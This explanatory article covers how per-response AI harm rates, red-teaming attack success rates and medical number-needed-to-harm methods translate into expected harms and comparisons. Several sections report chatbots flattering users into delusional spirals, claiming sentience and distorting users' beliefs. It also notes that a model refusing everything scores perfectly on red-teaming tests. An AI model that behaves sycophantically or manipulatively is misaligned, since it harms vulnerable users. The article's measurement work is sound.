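# Translating per-response harm rates into expected harms per deployment for AI systems

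## What does a harm rate count, and how does it grow with use?

Companies that build AI models, academic researchers and government institutes test the models for safety before release. A typical test sends a chatbot a fixed set of prompts, many of them written to provoke a harmful response. A grader, more often a program than a person, then labels each response as harmful or not. The harm rate is the proportion labeled harmful, so if 3 responses in 1,000 are harmful, the rate is 0.3%.

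Someone deciding whether to release that chatbot, buy it for a hospital or allow its sale needs to know how many people will come to harm because of it. The 0.3% alone isn't enough to work this out, because the answer also depends on how many responses the chatbot will give after release, and to how many people. Real users may ask easier or stranger questions than the testers did, and most people who get a bad answer may ignore it. Some of those who do come to harm would have done so anyway, with a search engine or with no help at all. Medical researchers account for harm that would have happened anyway by using the number needed to harm, which is how many people must take a treatment for one more of them to suffer a given harm than would have suffered it otherwise.

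### What the grader counts

A harmful response is an output that a grader judges able to cause harm, whether or not it hurts anyone. Realised harm is an injury or loss that a person actually suffers. A test made of written prompts contains no realised harm, because nobody with a real problem reads the answers.

Most published tests count harmful responses but don't estimate the harm that results. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a grader counts as having worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 of them (86.8%) report this rate. Only five define harmfulness in their own terms, and 23 give no definition. The review may miss industry reports and preprints, so the exact share may not hold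 for the whole field. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, similarly found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) they examined rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail shares.

The measured harm rate depends on the grader. Wan and colleagues ran eight common graders over the same 520 responses from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers read every response and put the figure at 5.0%. The severity threshold can matter even more. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), 141 of 1,250 responses (11.3%) scored above zero for harm, but only 7 (0.6%) reached the highest level. Both are legitimate harm rates for the same test, and multiplying them by a year's traffic would give very different totals. An expected number of harms therefore has to be reported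 with the threshold used to count them.

### Responses, conversations and users

A harm rate is the share of units with at least one harmful response, where a unit can be a single response, a conversation or a user. If the unit is a whole deployment, the question is whether it will produce any harmful response. Exposure is the number of units included in the harm count.

The same events give different rates depending on whether we count messages or users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, but in about 0.07% of users active in a given week. These percentages describe people in distress, not harmful responses, but harm rates also depend on the unit, because a user sends many messages and is counted if even one qualifies. Both figures come from production traffic, the real conversations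 users have with a released system. OpenAI says the error rates on its pre-release tests do not represent that traffic because it picks hard cases for those tests.

Red-teaming results often have a less obvious unit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that an attack success rate is a share of attack goals (getting a guide to building a phishing website, say), not of attempts, so it rises when more attempts are allowed per goal. They criticize a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and a rival 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, and the rival had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The 89% is therefore not a rate per response, and multiplying it by a number of responses would not give the expected number of harmful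 ones.

### Two formulas

The expected count is the average number of events to expect for a given exposure:

expected count = exposure × rate

A second formula gives the chance that at least one event happens in n units, if each unit has the same probability p and the units fail independently of one another:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each response independently has probability p of being harmful, then n responses are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one harmful response is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

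For example, p might be 1 in 100,000, a realistic order of magnitude for a rare kind of request. On a benchmark used by Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to clearly refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm. They multiply this by an estimate that such prompts make up 0.05% of real queries, which gives about 1 in 100,000.

| Responses | Expected harmful responses | Chance of at least one |
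|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | practically 100% |

At a rate of one harmful response per 100,000, a chatbot that gives a billion responses produces 10,000 harmful ones on average. Over 100,000 responses the expected count is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some runs of that length contain more than one and others contain none. A user who receives 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one, and a test of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same traffic has the same chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

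The two formulas suit different decisions. When even one failure would be unacceptable, the chance of at least one is the figure to watch. For ordinary harms in a large deployment, the expected number of failures is more useful, because the chance of at least one is near 100% whether the system is expected to fail ten times or ten thousand times.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Expectation* (2010), a textbook chapter, shows that a system with probability p of failing at each step takes an average of 1/p steps to reach its first failure, which here means 100,000 responses. Some AI studies call this reciprocal of the harm rate a number needed to harm, although the rate isn't adjusted for harms that would have happened without the system.

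Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The rate is per conversation and measures the potential for distortion, whether or not any occurred. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably an undercount, because people who act on bad guidance and regret it may never return to tell the chatbot.

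### When failures cluster

The expected count does not depend on independence. A University of Washington lecture on probability shows this with 100 letters placed at random into 100 addressed envelopes. Each letter has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in the right envelope, so the expected number of correct letters is 1, even though each letter's placement limits where the others can go. The at-least-one formula, however, is only reliable when the events are independent. With two letters, each has a 1 in 2 chance and the expected count is still 1, but either both are right or both are wrong. The chance of at least one correct letter is therefore 50%, while the formula gives 75%.

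Suppose the billion responses go to a million users, 1,000 each. If failures occur independently, the 10,000 harmful responses reach about 9,950 different people, nearly all of them once. The same 10,000 responses could instead go to 100 people, 100 each. The expected count is the same, but the share of users affected drops from about 1% to 0.01%. Which case is worse depends on the harm. If a single bad answer is enough to cause it, as with a wrong drug dose, the scattered failures endanger far more people. If the harm takes repeated exposure, the concentrated failures may be the only ones that hurt anyone.

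Some clustering is almost certain because prompts differ so much in risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that rewording a harmful query could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability and compute the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This formula accounts for differences in risk between prompts, but it still treats the outputs as independent once the queries are fixed, and it requires estimating p for queries that users have not yet sent.

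An average rate can't replace those separate probabilities. A set of prompts might have an average failure rate of 1%, with each prompt tried 392 times. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, 98% of the prompts will fail at least once. If one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, only 1% will. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied the randomness of models' output. On two Llama 2 models, the average failure rate per response stayed around 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of prompts that failed at least once in 49 tries kept rising with randomness, because more of the prompts had a small chance of failing.

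Harmful messages can also be concentrated among a few users, so a count of messages can give a badly misleading idea of how many people were involved. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of more than 20,000 messages per person. In 21.2% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. If about half of all the messages came from chatbots, that makes roughly 40,000 messages of this worrying kind, sent to at most 19 people. The logs can't be used to estimate a population rate, because the researchers recruited people who already reported harm. The messages were also labelled by a model, which matched the human majority on about 78% of a checked sample.

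Exposure may also depend on the failures. In the logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long. This is a correlation, and people who were going to talk for hours may be more likely to express such interest. But if the messages do prolong conversations, n is not a fixed amount of use, and making the chatbot less seductive would lower both the failure rate and the exposure.

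### Harms that build up over a conversation

The harm rate can also change as a conversation goes on. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The hundredth response may therefore be riskier than the first, and a test that uses only opening messages would then understate the risk to people who have long conversations. A per-response rate still exists in that case, but it varies with conversation length.

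Some harms occur without any single harmful response to count. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that a user's mental health can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe output, through compulsive use, lost sleep, social withdrawal and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. A grader who reads the conversation one message at a time may find nothing to mark, in which case the per-response harm rate is zero even though the user is unwell.

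*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the same process mathematically. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot, which is biased towards agreeing with whatever the user says, talks to an ideal reasoner, who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this user is at risk of gradually becoming confident in something false. The result concerns an idealised user and doesn't show how often this happens to real ones, but it suggests that the danger lies in the run of agreeable replies, so looking for a single bad reply may miss it.

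When a harm depends on the length of a conversation, the appropriate unit is the conversation, or the user over some weeks, and a rate for long conversations cannot simply be rescaled to short ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations of 100 responses ends with the user in a delusion. Dividing by 100 gives 1 in 100,000 per response, which looks like the rate in the table above. Applying that rate to someone who asks 100 unrelated questions on 100 different days gives the same 0.1% risk, which is almost certainly too high because the delusion needed a long conversation to develop.

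Existing tests are poorly suited to measuring such a rate. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of their 210 benchmarks (68%) use isolated, single-turn exchanges. Morrin proposes evaluating the whole dialogue, and observes that newer multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Studies of production traffic get closer, but Sharma and colleagues analysed each transcript separately for privacy reasons, so they could have missed a harm that built up across twenty conversations. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

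### From a test rate to a total

Yu and colleagues used a benchmark rate to estimate the yearly cost of lawsuits over copyright infringement by a chatbot. In the test, about 0.6% of copyright-related attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo succeeded. They assumed that 1% of real queries are attacks of this kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit, and that the platform handles 3.65 million queries a year. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.44 lawsuits a year. At roughly $31,600 each, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues offer the result only as an order of magnitude, and the 1% is a stand-in because it covers attacks of every sort. The estimate also doesn't account for infringement that would have happened without the chatbot.

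Converting a harm rate into expected injuries to people starts with the test rate, stated with its unit and grader. Someone then checks how production traffic differs from the test prompts and replaces the test rate with a rate for real use. Because only some harmful responses lead to realised harm, the next step is to estimate the risk of realised harm per conversation or per user. Subtracting the risk under a comparator, which is what would happen without the system or with an alternative to it, gives the excess risk. Multiplying the excess risk by the exposure (the number of conversations or users) gives the total number of additional harms.

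## How does medicine calculate and present a number needed to harm?

In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of patients the treatment and another group a placebo or an older treatment, then count the same event, such as a stroke, in both. In *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*, Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988) used the difference between the groups to calculate the number needed to treat (NNT), which is how many patients a doctor has to treat to prevent one bad outcome. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, argued that the NNT helps doctors more than the relative measures that trials usually report. They also noted that the treated group sometimes has more events than the control group, in which case the treatment may be harmful. The number needed to harm (NNH) applies the same calculation to that case.

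The term "number needed to harm" was slow to come into common use. Hildebrandt, Vervölgyi and Bender (2009), in *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes*, searched the 2003 to 2005 issues of four leading medical journals and found 62 trial reports that gave an NNT. Only one used the term. Two others used the longer "number needed to treat for one patient to benefit" and its counterpart for harm, which some researchers shorten to NNTB and NNTH.

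### The calculation

Suppose that 3% of people who take a drug for a year develop a stomach ulcer, compared with 2% of similar people who don't take it. The 2% is the baseline risk. In groups of 1,000, that means 30 people who take the drug and 20 who don't get ulcers.

relative risk = risk with the drug ÷ baseline risk = 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5

risk difference = risk with the drug − baseline risk = 3% − 2% = 1 percentage point, or 10 extra ulcers per 1,000 people

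NNH = 1 ÷ risk difference = 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100

If 3% of people who take a drug for a year get an ulcer, and 2% would have got one anyway, the drug causes on average one additional ulcer per 100 people. Its number needed to harm (NNH) is 100, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk (0.03 − 0.02). If the drug had instead lowered the risk from 3% to 2%, the same division would give a number needed to treat (NNT) of 100. Dividing the number of people exposed by the NNH gives the expected number of additional harms, so if 50,000 people take the drug for a year, it causes about 500 additional ulcers.

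IMI PROTECT's *NNH (Number Needed to Harm)*, a guide from a European drug-safety project, defines the NNH by the difference between the risk with the treatment and the risk under a comparator. Some AI studies instead use NNH to mean the reciprocal of the harm rate, which here would be 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33. Anyone who read that as a medical NNH would attribute all 30 ulcers per 1,000 to the drug instead of 10.

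The NNH depends on the baseline risk as well as the relative risk. If the same drug also raises the risk of a much rarer harm from 0.02% to 0.03%, the relative risk is still 1.5 but the NNH is 10,000.

| Harm | Baseline risk | Risk with the drug | Relative risk | Extra harms per 1,000 | NNH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 10 | 100 |
| Rare | 0.02% | 0.03% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 10,000 |

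The headline "Drug raises risk by 50%" would be accurate for both rows. Cook and Sackett cite trials in which drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in patients with either moderate or mild disease. In the moderate group the risk fell from 20% to 12%, so the NNT was 13. In the mild group the baseline risk was only 1.5%, so the NNT was 167. A doctor might well treat the moderate cases but not the mild ones, despite the same relative reduction.

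A risk difference can also mislead if the baseline risk is missing. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, notes in its handbook that a rise of two percentage points may be from 58% to 60% or from 1% to 3%. The NNH is 50 either way, but in the second case the treatment has tripled the risk.

### Harms per 1,000 in Cochrane reviews

A Cochrane review combines many trials, and the patients in those trials often differ in baseline risk. Relative effects tend to vary less between populations than absolute ones, so reviewers usually combine the relative risks first. They then choose a baseline for the people they want to inform and apply the combined relative risk to it. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, set out the procedure, which comes down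 to two lines:

risk with the treatment = assumed baseline risk × relative risk

extra harms per 1,000 = 1,000 × assumed baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

If the relative risk is below 1, the second line gives a negative number, which means harms prevented. In their example, nine trials tested compression stockings on flights longer than six hours. The stockings cut the risk of a symptomless blood clot in a deep vein to a tenth (relative risk 0.10, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.26). If 10 in 1,000 low-risk travellers get such a clot without stockings, about 1 in 1,000 will get one with them (interval 0 to 3), so stockings prevent about 9 clots per 1,000 travellers.

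The baseline of 10 per 1,000 is an assumption, and the result depends on it. In the seven trials that excluded high-risk travellers, the incidence was 1.45%. At that baseline of 14.5 per 1,000, stockings would prevent 13 clots per 1,000 travellers instead of 9. For high-risk travellers, the printed table seems to mix two baselines. It states 20 per 1,000, but its footnote gives 30. The table's result of 2 per 1,000 fits a baseline of 20, while its interval of 1 to 8 fits a baseline of 30.

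Schünemann and colleagues ask reviewers to report up to three typical baseline risks and to give the source and period of each in a footnote. They also warn that the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in the relative risk, so any error in the assumed baseline is additional. The same procedure could produce a figure for a chatbot if a trial had compared people with and without it and its future users' baseline risk were known.

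In another of their examples, 11 trials with 1,575 children on antibiotics counted side effects with and without probiotics. Side effects occurred in 2.3% of the children who took probiotics and 1.8% of those who didn't, which is 5 more per 1,000, with an interval from 10 fewer to 20 more. The reviewers calculated this difference by combining the trials' risk differences directly. The corresponding NNH is 200, but a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that the results are also compatible with probiotics causing no side effects. The reader also wouldn't know that the count combines chest pain with flatulence and low appetite, or that 5 of the 16 trials in the review didn't report side effects.

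### What the number needs beside it

Buonaiuto, Mangiacotti and colleagues (2026), in *Strengths and pitfalls of NNT and NNH in early breast cancer escalation trials*, calculated the NNT and NNH for ten trials that added a drug to standard breast cancer treatment or replaced part of it with a stronger one. Their results show that an NNH means little unless the outcome is named. In one of the trials, KATHERINE, 18% of patients on the newer drug stopped treatment because of side effects, against 2.1% on the older one, which gives an NNH of 6. Severe side effects affected 25.7% and 15.4% of patients, respectively, for an NNH of 10. There was one treatment-related death among roughly 740 patients on the newer drug and none on the older one, which would give an NNH of about 740 for death, based on a single case.

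The comparator matters as much. In the CREATE-X trial, doctors had to treat only 7 patients with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease, to prevent one recurrence or death within three years. But the control group received no further drug treatment, which Buonaiuto and colleagues think may partly explain why the number is so low. As standard care improves, the baseline risk falls and the NNT of an equally effective drug rises. The population also affects the NNT. Patients with an inherited BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of breast cancer, had a high risk of recurrence in the OlympiA trial and therefore more to gain from treatment.

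The number changes with the length of follow-up, even within one trial. In the NATALEE trial, the NNT to prevent a recurrence or death was 36 at three years and 22 at five, because the gap between the groups kept widening. In a short trial, a harm that appears late would look rarer than it is.

Rounding can also distort a small NNH. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford rounds every NNT up to the next whole number. This is cautious for a benefit, because it makes the treatment look slightly worse, but rounding up an NNH makes the treatment look safer. In NATALEE, 58.2% of patients on the added drug had severe side effects, compared with 17.9% of the others, a difference of 403 per 1,000. Buonaiuto and colleagues give the NNH as 3, which converts back to 333 per 1,000.

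Barría (2026), in *Interpreting Risk and Impact Measures in Nursing Research*, says that nursing studies seldom report a number needed to harm (NNH), partly because they concentrate on benefits and don't record adverse events.

### When people are followed for different lengths of time

The formulas above assume that researchers observe everyone for the same period, but in most long trials patients join on different dates and some drop out early. A patient who leaves after six months without a stroke may have one in month seven that the trial doesn't record. Dividing the number of strokes by the number of enrolled patients counts that patient as stroke-free for the whole trial.

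The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time an event occurs, the statistician divides the number of events by the number of patients still under observation to estimate the chance of having the event at that time. Multiplying the chances of not having the event at each of these times gives the probability of staying event-free up to any chosen point in the follow-up. The NNT or NNH at that point is the reciprocal of the difference between the groups' probabilities.

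Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed 734 published trials, of which 373 measured the time to an event. Of those 373, 34 reported a number needed to treat, and half of the 34 calculated it inappropriately, apparently from simple proportions. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers counted a calculation as appropriate when its method was unclear but its result matched their own.

One trial in people with impaired glucose tolerance, an early disturbance of blood sugar, reported that treating 40 people for 3.3 years would prevent one cardiovascular event. The 40 came from 32 events among 686 people on placebo and 15 among 682 on treatment, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points. But 3.3 years was only the average follow-up. Hildebrandt and colleagues enlarged the trial's Kaplan–Meier graph and read off the risks at 1,200 days (about 3.3 years), which were 4.10% on placebo and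 2.35% on treatment. That difference of 1.75 points gives an NNT of 57, with a confidence interval that includes the possibility that the treatment did harm.

The errors run in both directions. A published NNT of 23 should have been 18, one of 10 should have been about 15, and one of 39 was almost exactly right. Only 21 of the 62 NNTs in the review, and 6 of the 34 that involved time to an event, had confidence intervals, which would have shown how rough the figures were.

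Researchers can try to account for differences in duration by converting everything to a rate per patient-year. The reciprocal of a difference between rates is then a number of patient-years, and 100 patient-years could mean 100 people for a year or 10 people for ten years. Hildebrandt and colleagues accept such a figure as an approximate NNT only if the difference in rates stays constant over time and events are rare, for instance below 5%. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) shows what happens when researchers ignore duration. A review of 22 trials of tiotropium, a drug for chronic lung disease, reported a single NNT of 16 "over one year", although the trials lasted between 3 and 48 months. Calculated separately, the NNT was 15 for the 12-month trials, but 72 for the 3-month trials and 250 for the 48-month trials, which no rule for rescaling by time would have produced from the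 16.

Chatbot users also start and stop on different dates, and some stop because something went wrong. Counting harms per registered user would repeat the mistake that half of these trials made.

### Criticisms and replies

Statisticians dislike the NNT and NNH because both are reciprocals of a risk difference. If a treatment makes no difference, the formula divides by zero, so a confidence interval that includes no difference has to pass through infinity, as the one in the blood sugar trial did. Averaging NNHs also gives the wrong answer. Suppose a drug raises a risk by 1 percentage point in one population and by 0.1 points in another of the same size, so that the NNHs are 100 and 1,000. Their average is 550, which implies fewer than 4 additional harms if 1,000 people from each population take the drug. The actual number is 10 + 1 = 11, so the correct NNH for the two populations together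 is 182. For this reason Cochrane tells reviewers not to combine NNTs across trials.

Hildebrandt and colleagues accept these objections but think they matter little if people use the NNT only to explain a result to patients. Researchers can do all the statistical work on risks and relative risks and leave the division to the end. This seems right, but it reduces the NNH to a way of presenting a result already calculated in another form. A report that prints only the NNH makes further calculation harder for its readers.

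Another complaint is that an NNH from one population doesn't apply to another with a different baseline. D'Arrigo, Gori and colleagues (2023), in *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research*, advise against comparing NNTs from trials whose baseline risks differ. Cook and Sackett found that recalculating the NNT for each patient on ward rounds took time and sometimes led to mistakes, so they proposed a shortcut. If a patient's baseline risk is f times the baseline in the trial, and the relative risk is the same, the patient's NNT is the trial's NNT divided by f. For example, if the trial's NNT is 12.5, a patient with half the trial's baseline risk of stroke has an NNT of 25. The shortcut also works for harms. If the baseline falls from 2% to 0.02%, f is 0.01 and an NNH of 100 becomes 10,000, as in the table above.

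The shortcut assumes that the relative risk stays constant, which can't hold at every baseline. A relative risk of 1.5 applied to a baseline of 80% would give a risk of 120%. Assuming a constant risk difference is no safer, since a drug that lowers a risk by 10 percentage points can't do so for people whose risk is 7%. With rare harms, neither calculation gives an impossible risk, so the result won't show that the assumption was wrong.

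The NNH also doesn't show who is harmed. An NNH of 100 could mean that everyone's risk rises by 1 percentage point, or that a tenth of patients face an increase of 10 points and the rest face none. In the ulcer example, the drug might cause 10 ulcers per 1,000 people and prevent none, or cause 25 and prevent 15. A trial couldn't distinguish these cases because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the drug. Where researchers know which patients are vulnerable, they can publish a separate NNH for each group. Similarly, bpacnz, which issues guidance to prescribers in New Zealand, suggests considering a patient's own background risk before applying a population-wide figure, but neither approach helps when the vulnerable group is unknown.

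Severity is harder to account for, because the formula counts every event equally. D'Arrigo and colleagues describe a measure called the likelihood of being helped or harmed, which divides 1/NNT by 1/NNH. If the result is above 1, the benefits are taken to outweigh the risks. In the KATHERINE trial, the NNT to prevent a recurrence or death within five years was 8, and the NNH for stopping treatment because of side effects was 6. The result is 0.75, so by this rule the drug does more harm than good. Few patients would agree, since stopping a drug is much less serious than the return of cancer. To make the ratio useful, someone must first decide how many discontinued treatments are as bad as one recurrence.

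Defenders of the measure don't claim it settles such questions. *Number Needed to Treat (or Harm)* describes the measure as useful because it accounts for what would happen without the treatment, which a relative risk leaves out. Suissa finds it useful for comparing the deaths that low-dose aspirin prevents with the bleeding it causes. Buonaiuto and colleagues want doctors to use the NNT and NNH alongside relative measures and always with a confidence interval. They also note that an NNH may miss the burden of long-lasting side effects on a patient's daily life.

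### Which format do readers understand?

Experiments don't support the original case for the NNT, which was that doctors would find a number of patients easier to grasp than a probability. Cochrane's 2011 review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, combined 35 studies that made 83 comparisons between formats. Researchers presented the same risks in different formats to health professionals or members of the public, either to separate groups or to the same people in turn. They then measured how well people understood the information, how large they thought the effect was and how willing they were to accept the treatment or test.

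The review expresses each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Readers understood natural frequencies ("100 of 1,000 people") better than percentages ("10%"), with a difference of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.93). If scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the frequencies would do better than a random reader of the percentages about 69% of the time. All of these studies concerned diagnostic and screening tests, where readers often have to combine several probabilities, such as how common a disease is and how often the test is wrong. Whole numbers of people may help more with combining probabilities than with understanding a single risk of harm.

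The review compared relative risk reductions, absolute risk reductions and NNTs as ways to present the effects of treatments. In the table, a positive number means the first format in the pair scored higher.

| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v. absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v. NNT | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
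| Absolute reduction v. NNT | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

Readers understood the NNT worst. They understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but relative reductions made the same effect seem larger and were more persuasive. The NNT made effects look smallest. These experiments dealt with benefits, but if the same is true of harms, a company could make a risk look smaller by publishing it as an NNH.

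The review reports no separate result for the "1 in X" format, such as "1 in 33 with the drug and 1 in 50 without". An NNT is a "1 in X" statement about a difference, so its poor results are a reason for caution about the format, though not direct evidence against it. The format is also awkward for comparing risks, because a larger X means a smaller risk, and finding the difference between 1 in 33 and 1 in 50 takes more work than subtracting 20 per 1,000 from 30 per 1,000.

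Cochrane found no differences between health professionals and the public, which gives little support to presenting an NNH to experts and something simpler to everyone else. None of the studies involved policy makers, and none measured what people went on to do. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate quality.

For patients, members of the public and clinicians, the best-supported presentation gives the absolute risks with and without the treatment, and the difference between them. Schünemann and colleagues also prefer tables that show the risk difference, based on research into how readers use them. Stating all three figures as counts out of the same number of people is a reasonable extension of the findings on screening tests. In the ulcer example, 30 of 1,000 people who take the drug for a year get an ulcer, compared with 20 of 1,000 similar people who don't take it, so the drug accounts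 for 10. For the rarer harm, the counts would be 3 and 2 out of 10,000. Analysts who want to apply the result to another population also need the relative risk. An NNH can be added for a doctor who thinks in numbers of patients, but the experiments don't support printing it alone.

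## How does the choice of comparator change the answer?

In a medical trial, the baseline risk comes from the control group. Most tests of AI models have no control group, so anyone who wants to know how much harm a model adds has to decide what to compare it with. The alternative to a chatbot that gives medical advice might be a doctor, a search engine or no advice. The same harm rate can mean that the chatbot reduces harm compared with one of these and adds harm compared with another.

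### Compared with doing nothing

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 medical cases adapted from real consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated whether the benefits of each would outweigh its harms. A model makes an error of commission if its plan includes a harmful action, such as prescribing opioids for a simple urinary tract infection, and an error of omission if its plan leaves out a needed one, such as prescribing an antibiotic for that infection.

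In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues gave each model a "number needed to harm", which they defined as the reciprocal of the share of cases with a potentially severe error. The best model scored 11.5 (errors in 8.7% of cases) and the worst scored 4.5 (22.2%). A medical number needed to harm is calculated from the difference in harm rates between a treatment and a comparator. These scores have no comparator, so 11.5 doesn't mean that the best model's advice severely harms one additional patient in every 11 or 12.

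The researchers also scored an imaginary model that recommends no actions. It made a potentially severe error in one of every 3.5 cases (28.6%), which is worse than any real model. The best model's rate was 8.7%, or 19.9 percentage points lower. The reciprocal of that difference is a number needed to treat, and it means that using the best model instead of doing nothing avoids one such case in about every 5. Even the worst model avoids one in about every 16.

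| Version and system | Cases with a potentially severe error | Reciprocal harm rate | Compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, best model | 8.7% | 11.5 | avoids 1 in 5 |
| 2025, worst model | 22.2% | 4.5 | avoids 1 in 16 |
| 2025, no actions | 28.6% | 3.5 | |
| 2026, best system | 2.9% | 34 | avoids 1 in 3 |
| 2026, worst model | 24.6% | 4.1 | avoids 1 in 8 |
| 2026, no actions | 37% | 2.7 | |

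The 2026 version covers newer models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. It reports results as percentages of cases rather than NNH, although some captions kept from the older version still use the term. AMBOSS attributes the 2.9% to its own product, LiSA, in *Independent benchmark* (2026). Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools.

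The harm rate for doing nothing rose from 28.6% to 37% between the versions, even though both have 100 cases and 4,249 rated actions. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous in a few months, so the scoring probably changed. A harm rate from one version should therefore not be subtracted from a baseline in the other.

The benefit over doing nothing appears only because the benchmark counts omissions, which account for more than 80% of the severe errors in the 2026 version. A plan with no actions can't contain an error of commission. If the researchers had counted only those errors, doing nothing would have a harm rate of zero, and any model that ever recommended something dangerous would look worse. Red-teaming tests usually count only errors of commission, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score.

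All these figures describe potential harm if a doctor followed the plan as written, but nobody used these plans to treat patients. The grading program often marks an action as missing when the model only implied it, which probably makes the models look worse than they are.

### Compared with physicians

Doing nothing is an easy comparator to beat, and it is unrealistic here because every case began with a doctor already seeking advice. In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues also gave some of the cases to ten physicians. The physicians scored lower than the best model on safety and lower than the average model on completeness. They did about as well as the models on restraint, which measures how well a plan avoids inappropriate actions. These are composite scores, so they can't be converted into a number of harms avoided.

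For the 2026 version, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. This comparison is closer to what a hospital needs, because its doctors already have reference books and websites. The main result is again a composite score, which combines how many of the recommended actions were appropriate with how many of the needed actions the plan included, so a hospital can't use it to calculate a number needed to treat.

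Some physicians who could have used AI didn't. Those who did scored better than those who didn't, and this gap was larger than the gap between the assigned conditions. It is weaker evidence, though, because the physicians chose whether to use AI, and those who chose to may differ in other ways.

On this test, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it but lower than leading models alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the chatbot and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. Wu and colleagues calculate that physicians who added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans would have outscored both the physicians with AI and the model alone.

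### Choosing among several alternatives

Suppose 20 in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot about combining two medicines go on to take a dangerous dose. The table compares this risk with invented risks for five alternatives.

| Comparator | Harms per 1,000 with the comparator | Difference with the chatbot | NNT or NNH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50 | 30 fewer | NNT 33 |
| Previous version of the chatbot | 30 | 10 fewer | NNT 100 |
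| Web search | 25 | 5 fewer | NNT 200 |
| Rival chatbot | 15 | 5 more | NNH 200 |
| Pharmacist | 5 | 15 more | NNH 67 |

All five rows are correct, and a company could choose whichever suits it, but the right one depends on the decision. A developer replacing an old version needs the comparison with that version, but an update can reduce harm and still leave the chatbot more dangerous than a pharmacist. A buyer choosing between two products needs the comparison with the rival. In the 2026 NOHARM results, the worst model avoids one potentially severe case in 8 compared with doing nothing, but adds about one in 5 compared with the best system (24.6% − 2.9% = 21.7 points).

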